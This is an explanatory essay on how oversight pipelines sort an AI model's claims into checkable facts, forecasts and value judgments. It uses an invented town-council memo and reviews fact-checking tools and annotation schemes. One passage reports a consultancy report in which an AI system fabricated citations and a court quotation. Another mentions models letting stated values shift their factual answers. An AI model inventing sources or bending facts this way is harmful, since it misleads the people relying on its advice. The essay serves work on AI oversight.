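# Sorting AI Models' Claims into Checkable Facts, Forecasts and Value Judgments for Oversight

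## Three kinds of claim and why an overseer separates them

An AI model's answer to a request for advice usually mixes descriptions of what has happened, predictions of what will happen, and judgments about what is good or recommendations about what to do. An oversight pipeline is a sequence of automated and human steps that examines a model's output before anyone trusts it, publishes it or uses it to train a model further. The pipeline works on individual claims. A claim is a single assertion from the output, worded so that a reader can understand it without the surrounding text. "It got safer" is not a claim in this sense, because a reader can't tell what got safer or when.

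A checkable fact is a claim about the past or present that available evidence could show to be true or false. The label describes the type of claim, not its accuracy, so a wrong figure for last year's road collisions is still a checkable fact. A forecast is a claim about something that has not yet happened or that nobody yet knows. A value judgment is a claim that something is good, bad, important or acceptable, or that someone ought to do something. An overseer separates them because mistakes look different in each, and a method that finds mistakes in one can miss them in another.

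### A memo to a town council

Suppose a town has tried out a 20 mph speed limit on some of its streets, and the council asks an AI model what to do next. The model returns this (invented) memo:

1. The town recorded 212 injury collisions in 2025.
2. Average speed on the trial streets fell by 3 mph.
3. The trial caused the fall in collisions.
4. If the council extends the limit, collisions will be below 180 in 2027.
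5. The delay to drivers is a minor cost.
6. The trial was a success.
7. The council should extend the limit.

The collision count and the change in speed are checkable facts, and each is wrong if the records disagree with it. The claim that the trial caused the fall in collisions is also a checkable fact, because it is about the past and evidence can support or refute it, but that evidence is harder to get. A checker would want to know whether collisions fell just as much on similar streets that kept the old limit. If they did, the causal claim is probably wrong even though both numbers are right.

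The council cannot check the forecast when it reads the memo, because no record for 2027 exists yet. A count of 195 would later show that the forecast failed, but would not by itself show that the forecaster made a mistake. Someone who gives an 80 per cent chance to each of many events should expect about one in five of them not to happen. A forecaster makes a mistake by giving a probability out of line with the evidence at the time or, over many forecasts, probabilities that do not match how often the events occur. This forecast gives no probability, so the council may read it as near certain. It is also conditional, so it cannot be tested if the council drops the limit.

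"The delay to drivers is a minor cost" has a measurable part, the minutes lost on a typical trip, and a part that weighs those minutes against injuries. Two residents could agree on the minutes but disagree about the weighing, and they couldn't settle that disagreement by checking records. The judgment can still be faulty, because it may rest on a false premise, the conclusion may not follow from the reasons, or the memo may omit something that would matter to the council, such as slower buses. The recommendation to extend the limit can have the same faults. "The trial was a success" is a mixed claim because it combines a claim about results with a standard for success.

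Suppose the pipeline checks only the first two sentences. Many automated fact-checkers similarly set aside predictions and opinions before they start. The pipeline finds 212 in the police records and 3 mph in the speed survey. Both claims pass, so the council receives a "verified" memo even though nobody has examined its recommendation.

Even the confirmed figures support less than they seem to. The memo mentions a fall in collisions but doesn't give the previous year's figure, so the council cannot tell how large the fall was. The count of 212 covers the whole town, but the trial covered only some streets. Getting below 180 would take at least 33 fewer collisions than in 2025, a drop of about 16 per cent, and the memo gives no reason to expect one. A checker who takes the sentences one at a time has little reason to notice these problems. If the true count were 214, a strict pipeline would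 make the opposite mistake and reject the memo over an error that barely affects the advice.

Something similar happened in Australia in 2025. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had hired the consulting firm Deloitte, for 440,000 Australian dollars, to review a welfare system that automatically penalises jobseekers. According to Newsday (2025), Deloitte's report contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment and references to academic papers that do not exist. Chris Rudge, a Sydney University researcher, found up to 20 errors, and Deloitte agreed to a partial refund. A corrected version disclosed the use of a generative AI system. The department said that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed, according to the news story carried by AM 920 The Answer, *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated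 errors*. Deloitte said the same in City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*. They may well be right. But readers can catch invented references and quotations by looking them up, and correcting them does not show whether the recommendations were sound in the first place.

### Why the facts do not add up to a recommendation

Even if a more diligent checker confirmed the collision count, the speeds and the causal claim, and somehow knew that the forecast would come true, the recommendation would not follow. David Hume made the general point in *A Treatise of Human Nature* in 1739, where he complained that writers on morality reason for a while with "is" and "is not", then switch to "ought" without explaining how one could follow from the other. Russell, in *How to Prove Hume’s Law*, gives the modern version, which is that purely descriptive premises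 never entail a normative conclusion, one about what ought to be.

The memo's recommendation depends on a further premise, for instance that the council ought to keep any measure that prevents injuries and has only minor drawbacks. The recommendation follows once that premise is added, provided the delay is the only drawback. If the memo omits the premise, a council that follows the recommendation is accepting a principle it has never seen. Hume's modest lesson for practitioners is that a recommendation like this one rests on at least one value premise, so a reviewer should ask for that premise when a model has left it out.

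Philosophers dispute both what Hume meant and whether the thesis holds without exception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, the reading above dominated in the twentieth century, but other interpreters think he meant that people cannot first discover virtue and vice by reasoning alone, without feelings of approval and disapproval. An overseer doesn't need to settle what Hume meant, but the logical objections to the thesis matter a little more.

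Arthur Prior pointed out in 1960 that a fact entails any "either/or" statement that includes it as one half. If the English commonly drink tea, then either they do or every New Zealander ought to be shot, which seems to derive an "ought" from an "is". Pigden (2025), reviewing Russell's book *Barriers to Entailment*, answers that the inference stays valid if one replaces the part about New Zealanders with any nonsense. The fact about tea doesn't support the claim about New Zealanders, so this kind of inference can't help anyone justify a real recommendation.

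Another objection starts from the principle, which many philosophers accept, that "ought" implies "can". If so, "the council has no legal power to set this limit" entails that it is not the case that the council ought to set it, and a conclusion about what ought to be follows from a fact. Russell treats such cases as a real limit on Hume's law and builds an exception for them into the proof. A factual check in a pipeline can therefore rule out a recommendation, although it cannot establish one on its own.

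Value judgments are more than mere opinion and can be criticized. Pigden argues that the gap between facts and values does not support the view that value claims lack a truth value, because the same sort of gap separates the past from the future. No set of statements about collisions up to 2025 entails a count for 2027, yet nobody infers from this that predictions cannot be true. Forecasts and recommendations both go beyond the record, and a reviewer can ask what additional premise each relies on, such as an assumption that some pattern will continue or a principle about what matters.

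The logical separation also does not guarantee that a model keeps values out of its factual answers. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) includes a test for "value leakage", based on a finding by Betley and colleagues that models' answers to objective questions can change when they receive unrelated information about values or preferences. For example, a model told that the council is enthusiastic about slower streets might estimate the speed reduction differently. An overseer can use the label "checkable fact" to decide how to check a claim, but not as evidence that the claim is neutral.

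### Whether a forecast is already true or false

Aristotle asked whether a forecast such as "there will be a sea battle tomorrow" is true or false today. If it is already true, the battle seems unavoidable, and if it is already false, the battle seems impossible. On the usual reading, Aristotle concluded that the sentence is neither. Loss (2019), in *The Open Future*, calls philosophers who accept this "Aristotelians" and those who hold that such statements are already true or false "Ockhamists", after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham. Tulenheimo (2020), in *The Truth of Future Contingents*, defends a view of the Ockhamist kind, on which a prediction can be true now because of a later event, and that event can still be preventable.

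An overseer does not have to choose between these views, because on either one nobody can determine the answer from today's records. A pipeline that marks the 2027 forecast "false" or "verified" in 2026 is making an error on both views. At that point, anyone can report only how well the evidence supports the forecast.

A forecast can be worth reporting before its outcome is known. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* contrasts two predictions about tomorrow: that the sun will rise, and that exactly 3,245 pigeons will walk in Piazza San Marco. It seems correct to assert the first and not the second, and the only difference is the evidence available now. Most philosophers in the debate also want to keep the principle that a predicted event either will happen or will not, though some three-valued logics give it up. Scoring forecasts relies on a practical version of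 that principle. For a forecast that depends on a council's limit, people can agree in advance which official count to use and what happens if the council drops the limit, and then wait. The decision under those rules on whether the forecast came true is called its resolution.

### "Truthful AI" and claims that nobody can settle

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) gave an early and detailed treatment of these problems in AI oversight in *Truthful AI*. They asked what standard society should apply to AI systems' assertions, given that one system could tell personalised falsehoods to millions of people. They preferred truthfulness, which compares a statement with the world, to honesty, which compares it with what the system believes. It is unclear what many AI systems believe, if anything, and a rule that rewarded only sincerity could encourage systems to believe convenient falsehoods.

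Since no evaluator knows everything that is true, their proposed standard is that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods". These are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, when the system could feasibly have recognised this. Certifiers would test systems before release, and adjudicators would rule on challenged statements afterwards. If a statement contains several claims, the evaluators would judge each one separately, in the context of the others.

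Claims whose truth is disputed or not yet known cause much of the difficulty. They are easier to assess when evaluators can estimate a probability themselves. If a system makes a claim about the weather somewhere on a particular day next year, evaluators can compare it with the usual weather there. They could assess the council's forecast in a similar way, by checking how often the town's collision count has dropped by 16 per cent in two years, and how often it has done so after a change like this one.

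For questions on which informed people reasonably disagree, such as the effect of minimum wages on employment, Evans and colleagues suggest judging how confidently a claim is stated instead of which answer it gives. A flat assertion that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment would count as negligent, while a hedged version that mentions the disagreement would pass. Under that test, "the trial caused the fall in collisions" would probably fail unless it were softened to something like "the trial probably contributed, though other causes are possible". The rule is deliberately permissive because the approved answer is sometimes wrong and people need to be free to challenge it. Even a claim that the Earth is flat could pass if the system adds that almost every scientist disagrees. Evans and colleagues concede that caveats could multiply until readers ignore them, and that hedging may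 not protect some users from a skilled deceiver.

Adjudicators may use any evidence that emerges after a system makes a statement, but they should call the statement negligent only if it was unreasonable given the information available at the time. A sensible forecast that turns out wrong is therefore not an offence.

For systems that give probabilities, Evans and colleagues also recommend testing calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the claims turn out true. They warn against relying on it alone. A system that assigned 90 per cent to nine clearly true claims and one clearly false one would look perfectly calibrated, even if the false claim was the one that mattered.

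All of this requires evaluators who understand a topic at least as well as the system does, and they were easier to find in 2021 than they are now. The chapter on evaluation also contains no separate test for value judgments, which is where the council most needs help. Elsewhere, Evans and colleagues suspect that AI systems should be free to express almost any opinion with a suitable caveat, largely because they fear that political interests could capture whatever body decides what counts as true. That is a good reason not to have an official list of correct values. But under this approach, "in our view, the council should extend the limit" would probably pass, however poor the reasoning behind it.

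The closest remedy they offer is to ask the system follow-up questions, which they call truthfulness amplification. A councillor could ask the model, "Would a day of independent research be likely to change my mind about your recommendation?" The answer might reveal the missing baseline or the slower buses, but only if the model is truthful about what it left out.

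## What automated fact-checking does with forecasts and value judgments

Evans and colleagues proposed in 2021 that evaluators should judge each claim in a statement separately, and software now does this routinely. A typical automated fact-checker splits a long answer into claims, looks for evidence on each, gives each a verdict and combines the verdicts into a score. Forecasts and value judgments fit badly into that procedure. Some methods count them as errors, and others delete them before checking starts.

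### From an answer to a score

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) built the fact-checking method that most later ones start from. They asked three AI systems to write biographies of 183 people. Annotators, with help from a language model, broke each biography into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. Other annotators compared every atomic fact with English Wikipedia and marked it as supported, not supported or irrelevant. A system's score is the share of its atomic facts that Wikipedia supports, averaged over the biographies it agreed to write. The version of ChatGPT available then scored 58 per cent.

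This works only if nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a statement. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they mostly meet that condition, but when they examined 30 unsupported statements from PerplexityAI, a search-based chatbot, they classed five as subjective. One was that an actor's achievements "will surely prove to be as heroic" as those of his characters. PerplexityAI had copied the line from a journalist quoted on Wikipedia. The line is both a forecast and a value judgment, but it counted as a factual error in the score.

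In 2024, Wei and colleagues extended the approach beyond biographies with the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE). According to *HalluLens* (2025), SAFE also breaks an answer into individual facts but checks them against Google Search results instead of a fixed source.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected in *VERISCORE* that both methods treat every claim as something that evidence could prove true or false. In their method, VeriScore, a language model reads each sentence along with its neighbours and writes out only the verifiable claims, worded so that each makes sense alone. The software then uses each claim as a Google query and collects up to ten results, and a model decides whether they support the claim.

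"Unsupported" rarely means "false" here. When annotators checked 320 claims against search results, the results supported 55 per cent, contradicted fewer than 3 per cent and were inconclusive for the rest. Song and colleagues therefore merged the contradicted and inconclusive claims into a single "unsupported" category.

To calculate the score for one answer, let C be the number of claims that the extractor keeps and S the number of those that the search results support. K is the median number of claims that the extractor finds in answers to the same type of prompt. Then:

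- Precision: P = S / C
- Recall: R = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K
- Combined score: F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S is 0

Precision falls when the answer contains unsupported claims, and recall falls when it contains too few supported ones. A model's VeriScore is the average of F1@K over many prompts. A claim that the extractor discards is in neither C nor S, so it affects neither precision nor recall.

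Suppose the extractor keeps only three claims from the town council's memo in the previous section: the collision count, the speed reduction and the claim that the trial caused the fall in collisions. The search results support the two figures but not the causal claim, and K is 4. Precision is then 2/3, recall is 1/2, and the combined score is about 0.57. The score would be the same if the memo predicted fewer than 20 collisions instead of fewer than 180, and recommended scrapping the limit instead of extending it.

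Discarded claims can still lower a model's score indirectly, because they take up space that supported facts could have filled. An answer containing only advice and predictions has no supported claims, so it scores 0, the same as an answer in which every fact is wrong. Anyone using the score on requests for advice should check C before concluding that a low-scoring model is inaccurate.

### What each method leaves out

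FActScore and SAFE extract every claim in a text, whether or not it can be verified. Song and colleagues hired annotators to compare the claims that SAFE and VeriScore extracted from the same texts, and the annotators complained that SAFE's lists included "I am 1000% better" and "My grandpa assembled a TV". To save time and money, the comparison left out a later step in SAFE that removes irrelevant claims. Song and colleagues report that this step also removes verifiable claims.

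VeriScore extracts claims that describe a single event or state, and ignores advice, fiction and subjective opinion. Annotators preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's 93 per cent of the time, but they were choosing the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content. The result shows that VeriScore filters out unverifiable content well, but leaves open whether that content should be filtered out.

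VeriScore's list of exclusions does not name forecasts. *VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025), which presents a faster version, gives a longer list that adds hypotheticals, suggestions, instructions and personal experiences. Forecasts are presumably excluded, either as hypotheticals or because the event has not happened yet, but the definition leaves that decision to the extracting model.

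*FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to label each part of an answer as a fact, a claim, an instruction, a question or one of a few other types. None of the types is for forecasts. Only facts and claims are then checked, using Google Search. A "claim" here is a statement that expresses a position or viewpoint, so the checks include many value judgments. One of the paper's examples is the statement that the difference between two graphics cards is "relatively small", which resembles the memo's "the delay to drivers is a minor cost". A checker could look up the size of the difference, but would also need to know what counts as small.

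The checker can label such statements "undecidable", but they lower a model's score as much as false ones do, because Fatahi Bayat and colleagues rank models by the share of checked statements that are supported. By this measure, the largest Llama 3.1 model did no better than a version about a sixth of its size. It made fewer unsupported statements but more undecidable ones, partly because it used words such as "solid" and "well-known" more often. For example, it called a guide to the Debian operating system "a solid foundation" for understanding the basics, which the checker marked undecidable. The smaller model called the same book a guidebook to the basics, which the checker marked as supported.

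*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) includes a different prompt for deciding whether a claim is verifiable, and this one does address forecasts. Liu and Wang say they adopted it from FactBench. It requires a verifiable claim to be about the past or present, and it rejects speculation about the future unless the claim itself states a condition. It accepts claims of the form "if X were to happen, then Y would occur," on the grounds that a reader can judge whether they are logical and plausible.

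The memo's forecast would probably count as verifiable, but only because it begins "If the council extends the limit". Yet that condition makes the forecast harder to verify, because nobody can test it if the council drops the limit. Judging whether a forecast is plausible is useful, but it differs from finding evidence that a claim is true, so a pipeline should report the two under different labels.

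### One memo, four scores

Researchers also call a claim "unverifiable" when evidence could settle it but they found none. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had language models write encyclopedia articles from memory and told the claim extractor to avoid opinions and hedging. For GPT-5 mini's articles on subjects that Wikipedia covers, Wikipedia supported an average of 68.4 per cent of the claims and refuted 1.2 per cent. The paper calls the other 30.5 per cent unverifiable, although most of those claims are presumably ordinary checkable facts that Wikipedia doesn't mention. It reports precision separately, as the share of supported claims among those either supported or refuted, which would be about 98 per cent on these averages.

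The choice of denominator matters just as much for the council's memo. Suppose that each of its seven sentences is one claim, that the evidence supports the two figures, and that no checker can settle the others. Suppose also that the FactBench labeller treats the recommendation as an instruction and drops it.

| Whose measure | What goes in the denominator | Result for the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | Every claim | 2 of 7 (29%) |
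| Fatahi Bayat and colleagues | Everything labelled a fact or a claim | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| Song and colleagues (precision only) | Verifiable claims | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| Saeed and Razniewski (precision) | Claims that evidence supports or refutes | 2 of 2 (100%) |

These results would be the same if the memo gave the council the opposite advice. An overseer who receives a factual-error rate from an AI developer should therefore ask which claims the developer counted and how it treated those that got no verdict. Without those answers, the overseer cannot tell whether the rate covers forecasts and recommendations, or compare it with another developer's.

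Even among checkable facts, these scores depend on more than accuracy. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) used VeriScore to compare several methods of training models to be more factual. It found that VeriScore gives credit for supported claims that are irrelevant to the question. Removing those claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for the models that wrote long answers. The evidence source, the value of K and the judging model each changed the results more than any training method did.

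### How Claimify deletes a forecast

The methods above mostly keep or drop whole claims. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a Microsoft Research method that also edits sentences. Claimify uses a language model to check each sentence, in context, for verifiable content. It drops sentences that have none and rewrites partly verifiable ones to keep only the verifiable part. Later stages set aside ambiguous sentences and split the rest into separate claims.

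In one Claimify example, an answer included the claim that mining, logging and other human activities threaten some organisms, which "may not survive much longer" unless people act to conserve them. Claimify kept the statement about present threats but deleted the warning about survival, because the model classified it as speculative. The rewritten sentence is easier to check, but it omits the prediction and the suggestion that people should act. The fact-checker's verdict would therefore not depend on how long the organisms had left.

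Claimify leaves out unverifiable content by design. When Metropolitansky and Larson compared extraction methods, they counted explicitly keeping such content as an error. Claimify performed best overall on this and their other tests, and a method that preserved every forecast would have done worse.

A forecast can still be selected for checking if the writer attributes it to someone. One example in the instructions for Claimify's model is a sentence saying that some economists expect a new regulation to double production costs immediately, while others predict a gradual increase. The model should leave that sentence unchanged but reject "AI could lead to advancements in healthcare". This makes sense because a fact-checker can look up what economists have predicted, but a "supported" verdict would confirm only that they made the predictions. If the council's memo said that "the police expect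 collisions to fall below 180", a pipeline could verify the sentence without anyone considering whether the police were likely to be right.

Claimify also loses some forecasts at the ambiguity stage. One sentence cited CNN on the benefits of solar power and added that solar could dominate the US electricity grid "as early as 10 years from now". The model could not determine which year the ten years started from, or whether the prediction came from CNN or the writer, so Claimify set the whole sentence aside. Someone assessing the forecast would need to resolve both questions, but the pipeline does not refer them to anyone.

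Metropolitansky and Larson had three annotators label which sentences in 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot contained factual claims. The researchers excluded fragments, references and similar material, along with sentences that Claimify flagged as too ambiguous. Of the 5,900 sentences left, 63 per cent contained at least one factual claim.

The other 37 per cent, or about 2,200 sentences, were probably not all forecasts and value judgments. The guidelines told annotators to reject opinions, advice and speculation about the future, but also remarks too general to check, statements that the chatbot had failed to find something, and most sentences that only introduce or sum up others.

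The 63 per cent also contains plenty of judgments, because a sentence qualified if any part of it was factual. Under the guidelines, for example, "Smith's advocacy for renewable energy is crucial in addressing these challenges" is factual because a checker can confirm that Smith advocates renewable energy. The share of sentences containing a forecast or a value judgment, which Metropolitansky and Larson did not count separately, could therefore be higher or lower than 37 per cent. Their chatbot wrote its answers from web search results, so answers to requests for personal advice may well contain fewer facts.

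### What people ask fact-checkers to check

Leaving out forecasts and value judgments would matter less if people only wanted to check facts. Ghafouri, Sallami and colleagues (2026), in *What do people want to fact-check?*, asked people to submit statements they were unsure about to an AI fact-checking system. Removing participants who failed an attention check left 2,473 statements from 457 people. A language model then labelled each statement by its form, how verifiable it was and what period it referred to, among other things.

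The model labelled 21.4 per cent of the statements as unverifiable, 8.7 per cent as about the future and 4.5 per cent as normative, meaning that they made a value judgment or said what someone should do. A statement can fall into more than one of these groups, so the percentages should not be added together. In a sample from FEVER, a widely used fact-checking benchmark, the model labelled only 3.1 per cent of statements as unverifiable and essentially none as normative. FEVER therefore tests a checker on very few of the kinds of statement that cause the most trouble here.

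The system scored every statement, including the unverifiable ones, from 0 (false or unsupported) to 1 (true or well supported). A moral opinion could therefore get a score on the same scale as a question about the population of Texas. Unverifiable statements averaged 0.40, normative ones 0.45 and those about the future 0.46, compared with 0.61 for statements that a checker could verify directly.

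Scores near 0.5 are supposed to indicate mixed or uncertain evidence, so an average of 0.40 might mean that the system usually gave scores near the middle, or that it rated some opinions as clearly true and more of them as clearly false. Ghafouri and colleagues do not report how much the scores for unverifiable statements varied. The standard deviation across all statements was large, at 0.38, so at least some of the unverifiable ones probably received scores far from 0.5.

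The labels are questionable because nobody checked them by hand, as the researchers acknowledge, and because the prompts contain some odd examples. The prompt about form gives "Kamala Harris will run for president in 2028" as an example of a descriptive statement, while the prompt about verifiability gives "JD Vance will run for President in 2028" as an example of an unverifiable one. These do not strictly contradict each other, because one label is about how a statement is phrased and the other is about whether evidence could settle it. But neither label indicates that anyone will be able to check both predictions in 2028, which is the most useful thing for the user to know about them.

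The verifiability prompt also counts as unverifiable a claim that a named politician is on a particular list, though documents could in principle settle it. For claims on the border between "indirectly verifiable" and "unverifiable", the prompt's usual instruction is to choose "unverifiable". Both choices probably raise the 21.4 per cent figure, at least if "unverifiable" is supposed to mean that evidence could never settle the question. The study is good evidence that people bring forecasts and value judgments to fact-checkers, but weaker evidence about how often they do. The researchers also recruited English speakers online and asked them for statements, so ordinary users might submit a different mix.

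### Is it a mistake to filter them out?

Automated fact-checkers have good reasons to filter out unverifiable statements. A search engine cannot establish that the council should extend the speed limit. Marking that recommendation "supported" because several newspapers favour lower limits would treat popularity as truth, while marking it "unsupported" would penalise the model for giving the advice the council asked for. Song and colleagues make the second criticism of FActScore and SAFE. Ghafouri and colleagues worry that spurious verdicts on unverifiable statements could wrongly increase people's certainty.

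Filtering also saves money. Rajendhran and colleagues estimate that VeriScore needs about 60 model calls and searches, and about 100 seconds, to process a typical answer. Each extra claim adds a search and another call to the verifying model, and both are wasted if no search result could settle the claim.

These arguments are convincing reasons not to rate value judgments as true or false, and they also apply to rating forecasts that way today. But if a pipeline deletes a forecast, reviewers can't estimate its likelihood or check it later, when it will often have a definite answer.

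Researchers test models' opinions for political bias and their confidence for calibration, so defenders of filtering can also reply that other tests cover what the fact-checker leaves out. But these tests usually measure how a model behaves across a set of questions the tester chose. A model could show no political lean on any of them and still fail to tell the council about slower buses.

Calibration tests can also leave out forecasts, as the fact-checkers do. Liu and Wang train a model to state its confidence in each claim it makes, and measure how well that confidence matches the claim's accuracy. But they also train it to make claims that pass the verifiability prompt, which excludes unconditional speculation about the future. Their calibration results are therefore little evidence of how well the model would forecast.

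The criticism is correct for individual answers, because when a pipeline approves the council's memo, no bias or calibration test has covered that memo's forecast or recommendation. An overseer could fix part of this with little extra work, since Claimify's model already explains each rejection and often identifies the rejected sentence as a recommendation or speculation. A pipeline could save the rejected sentences with their explanations and send them to a reviewer. It would need better categories first, because Claimify's "no verifiable claims" label covers a prediction about medical advances, a tip about public transport and a sentence that introduces a list.

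## Choosing the categories and splitting mixed claims

An overseer who wants to keep the sentences that fact-checkers discard needs labels for them. Several sets of labels already exist, mostly for political speech and public comments, but their designers had other purposes. Each set works well for some of the claims in the council's memo but doesn't clearly distinguish the rest.

### Existing schemes

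ClaimBuster, an early automated fact-checking system, relies on sentences that people sorted into three classes. *A Benchmark Dataset of Check-worthy Factual Claims* (Arslan, Hassan and colleagues, 2020) describes how paid participants, mostly students, labelled candidates' statements in US presidential debates from 1960 to 2016. A check-worthy factual sentence makes a claim whose truth the public would want to know, such as a figure for last month's job losses. An unimportant factual sentence makes a claim that few people would bother to check, such as "I am a son of a Methodist minister". All other sentences, 66 per cent of the total, were classed as non-factual.

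The non-factual class includes a promise ("I'll get America and North America energy independent"), an evaluation ("I think the Head Start program is a great program") and a recommendation ("We need to cut the business tax rate in America"), along with many questions. Forecasts don't always fall into this class. One of the two sentences that the best participants skipped most often was a 77-word warning about NAFTA, the North American trade agreement. It combined claims about Mexican wages with a prediction of "a giant sucking sound of jobs being pulled out" of the United States. The participants who did label it settled on "check-worthy factual".

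Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, wanted labels that did not depend on a claim's importance, because importance changes with the news and the charity preferred to let its fact-checkers judge it. Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues developed seven categories with the charity's staff in *Towards Automated Factchecking* (2018), and 80 volunteers applied them to subtitles from British political television. The shares below come from the 4,080 sentences where most of the sentence's annotators agreed.

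| Full Fact category | Example, some shortened | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not a claim | "What do you think?" | 54.8% |
| Other type of claim | "He has advocated for a junk food tax" | 23.3% |
| Quantity in the past or present | One in four people wait over six weeks to see a doctor | 9.9% |
| Prediction | School funding will have fallen by 5% by 2019, according to the Institute for Fiscal Studies | 4.4% |
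| Personal experience | "I can't save for a deposit" | 3.0% |
| Correlation or causation | "Grammar schools don't aid social mobility" | 2.6% |
| Current laws or rules | One adult may care for fewer children in the UK than elsewhere in Europe | 1.9% |

Konstantinovskiy and colleagues have a category for forecasts but none for value judgments. An early draft listed opinion as a type of non-claim, but they dropped it, along with several other labels, because such choices sometimes forced annotators to make their own political judgments. An annotator who meets "the trial was a success" must therefore choose between "other type of claim" and "not a claim", the two categories that the volunteers confused most often.

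A scheme for public comments has the opposite gap. In 2018, Park and Cardie, in *A Corpus of eRulemaking User Comments for Measuring Evaluability of Arguments*, labelled 731 comments that people had sent to a US regulator about debt collection. Their five types are:

- Fact: a process usually takes two years or more.
- Testimony: "We receive repeated calls trying to get contact information".
- Value: a double penalty on the consumer is "certainly unfair".
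- Policy: debt collectors should not be allowed to contact other people more than once.
- Reference: a web address or a citation.

Value was the largest type, at about 44 per cent of the units Park and Cardie labelled. Their scheme has no separate type for forecasts, and they count a claim as verifiable only if evidence for it could exist when someone makes it, which rules out predictions. *Toward Machine-assisted Participation in eRulemaking* (Park, Blake and Cardie, 2015), which presents the model behind the scheme, gives "They will lose business eventually" as an example of a value claim.

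They grouped forecasts with value judgments because they wanted software that would prompt commenters for missing support, and it could ask for only two things, evidence or a reason. Nobody can produce evidence today that a business will lose customers, so the software should ask for a reason, as it would for a value judgment. *LegalHalluLens* (2026) applies a similar principle to contracts, sorting claims into numbers, dates, obligations and other facts according to what makes each hard to verify. The principle suits oversight too, but an overseer can also wait and score the forecast, so forecasts should have their own category.

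The newest of the four main schemes adds information about who is making a claim and how sure they sound. Goldin, Wigderson and colleagues (2025), in *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings*, labelled almost 5,000 sentences from Israel's parliament. Annotators used versions of the ClaimBuster and Full Fact labels and also recorded the source of each claim, whether that source presented it as certain, probable or possible, and any hedges, quantities and dates. For instance, the claim that Israel has 700,000 pensioners contains a quantity, and the speaker presents it as certain.

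In the council's memo, these labels would show that the model's forecast for 2027 is worded as confidently as its collision count for 2025. They would help less with the value judgments. Goldin and colleagues separate sentences that express an attitude from those that express knowledge or an estimate, but they put "this issue of fare parity is an important one" in the knowledge group, with high confidence. One of their examples of a claim worth checking is that the budget is "the best way for a government to express its vision".

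The table shows how annotators would probably label the memo under the other three schemes.

| Memo sentence | ClaimBuster | Full Fact | Public comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 212 collisions in 2025 | Check-worthy fact | Quantity | Fact |
| 2. Speeds fell by 3 mph | Check-worthy fact | Quantity | Fact |
| 3. The trial caused the fall | Check-worthy fact | Correlation or causation | Fact |
| 4. Below 180 in 2027 if extended | Unclear | Prediction | Value |
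| 5. The delay is a minor cost | Non-factual | Other, or not a claim | Value |
| 6. The trial was a success | Non-factual | Other, or not a claim | Value |
| 7. The council should extend the limit | Non-factual | Other, or not a claim | Policy |

ClaimBuster would give the council's most important sentence the same label as a rhetorical question. Full Fact's labels would identify the forecast but could miss all the advice. The public-comment labels would identify the advice but group the forecast with opinions. Newer tools are not necessarily better. The extraction prompt in *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) offers five types: "factual", "numerical", "historical", "definition" and "other". A forecast or a judgment would have to go under "other", if the model extracted it at all.

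### How well annotators agree

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between annotators, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Full Fact's volunteers reached 0.46 on the seven categories. In *Content Analysis*, Klaus Krippendorff advises against drawing even tentative conclusions from labels with an alpha below about 0.67.

Konstantinovskiy and colleagues then tried two ways of merging the categories into "claim" and "non-claim". In one, only quantities counted as claims, and alpha rose to 0.70. But that version left out predictions and personal experiences altogether, so its alpha doesn't show whether people can recognise a forecast. In the other, predictions counted as claims alongside quantities, causal claims and laws, and alpha was 0.53. The team chose the version with lower agreement because Full Fact's fact-checkers were especially anxious not to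 miss claims.

A fair number of the disagreements involved predictions. The paper's table lists 103 between "prediction" and "not a claim" and 87 between "prediction" and "other type of claim". Since the 4.4 per cent figure covers only sentences with a majority label, the true share of predictions could well be higher.

Park and Cardie's two annotators agreed more, with an alpha of 0.65 on the five types. The comparison is loose because the texts, the categories and the number of annotators all differed. The two often disagreed about sentences that mixed fact with feeling, such as one that began "Unfortunate, but yes they are allowed to deny due process". They had to guess whether the writer mainly wanted to report something or complain about it. Park and Cardie note that smaller units would solve this but make it harder for software to find where each unit starts and ends.

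Arslan and colleagues report no overall agreement statistic for ClaimBuster. The 101 participants whose labels they relied on answered 95 per cent of hidden test sentences correctly, but had qualified by doing well on those same sentences. *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (Majer and Šnajder, 2024) lists agreement scores from about 0.4 to 0.75 for four other datasets, measured with several different statistics. None of these figures measures how well people sort claims into facts, forecasts and value judgments, but they do suggest that an overseer should expect and plan for a good deal of disagreement.

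### One label or several

Giving each claim a single label is quick and makes the results easy to count, but it works badly when a claim has two features that matter. Full Fact's example of a prediction attributes its forecast of a fall in school funding to the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a research institute. The sentence is therefore also a quotation, which Full Fact would file under "other type of claim". A single label can record only the forecast or the quotation.

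The problem gets worse with longer texts. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), a language model labels each discussion post as fact, value or policy, based on the claim the post ultimately defends. One label per post suits a study of which topics people argue about, but this method would label the whole memo "policy", and nobody would check the collision count.

The alternative is to ask separate questions about each claim:

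- When will the evidence exist?
- What sort of evidence would settle the matter?
- Does the claim evaluate or recommend anything?

For the collision count, the answers are "now", "police records" and "no". For the forecast, they are "early 2028, if the council extends the limit", "the official count" and "no". For "The delay to drivers is a minor cost", they are "now", "journey times, but only in part" and "yes". These last three answers together show that the claim is mixed, which a single label would not show.

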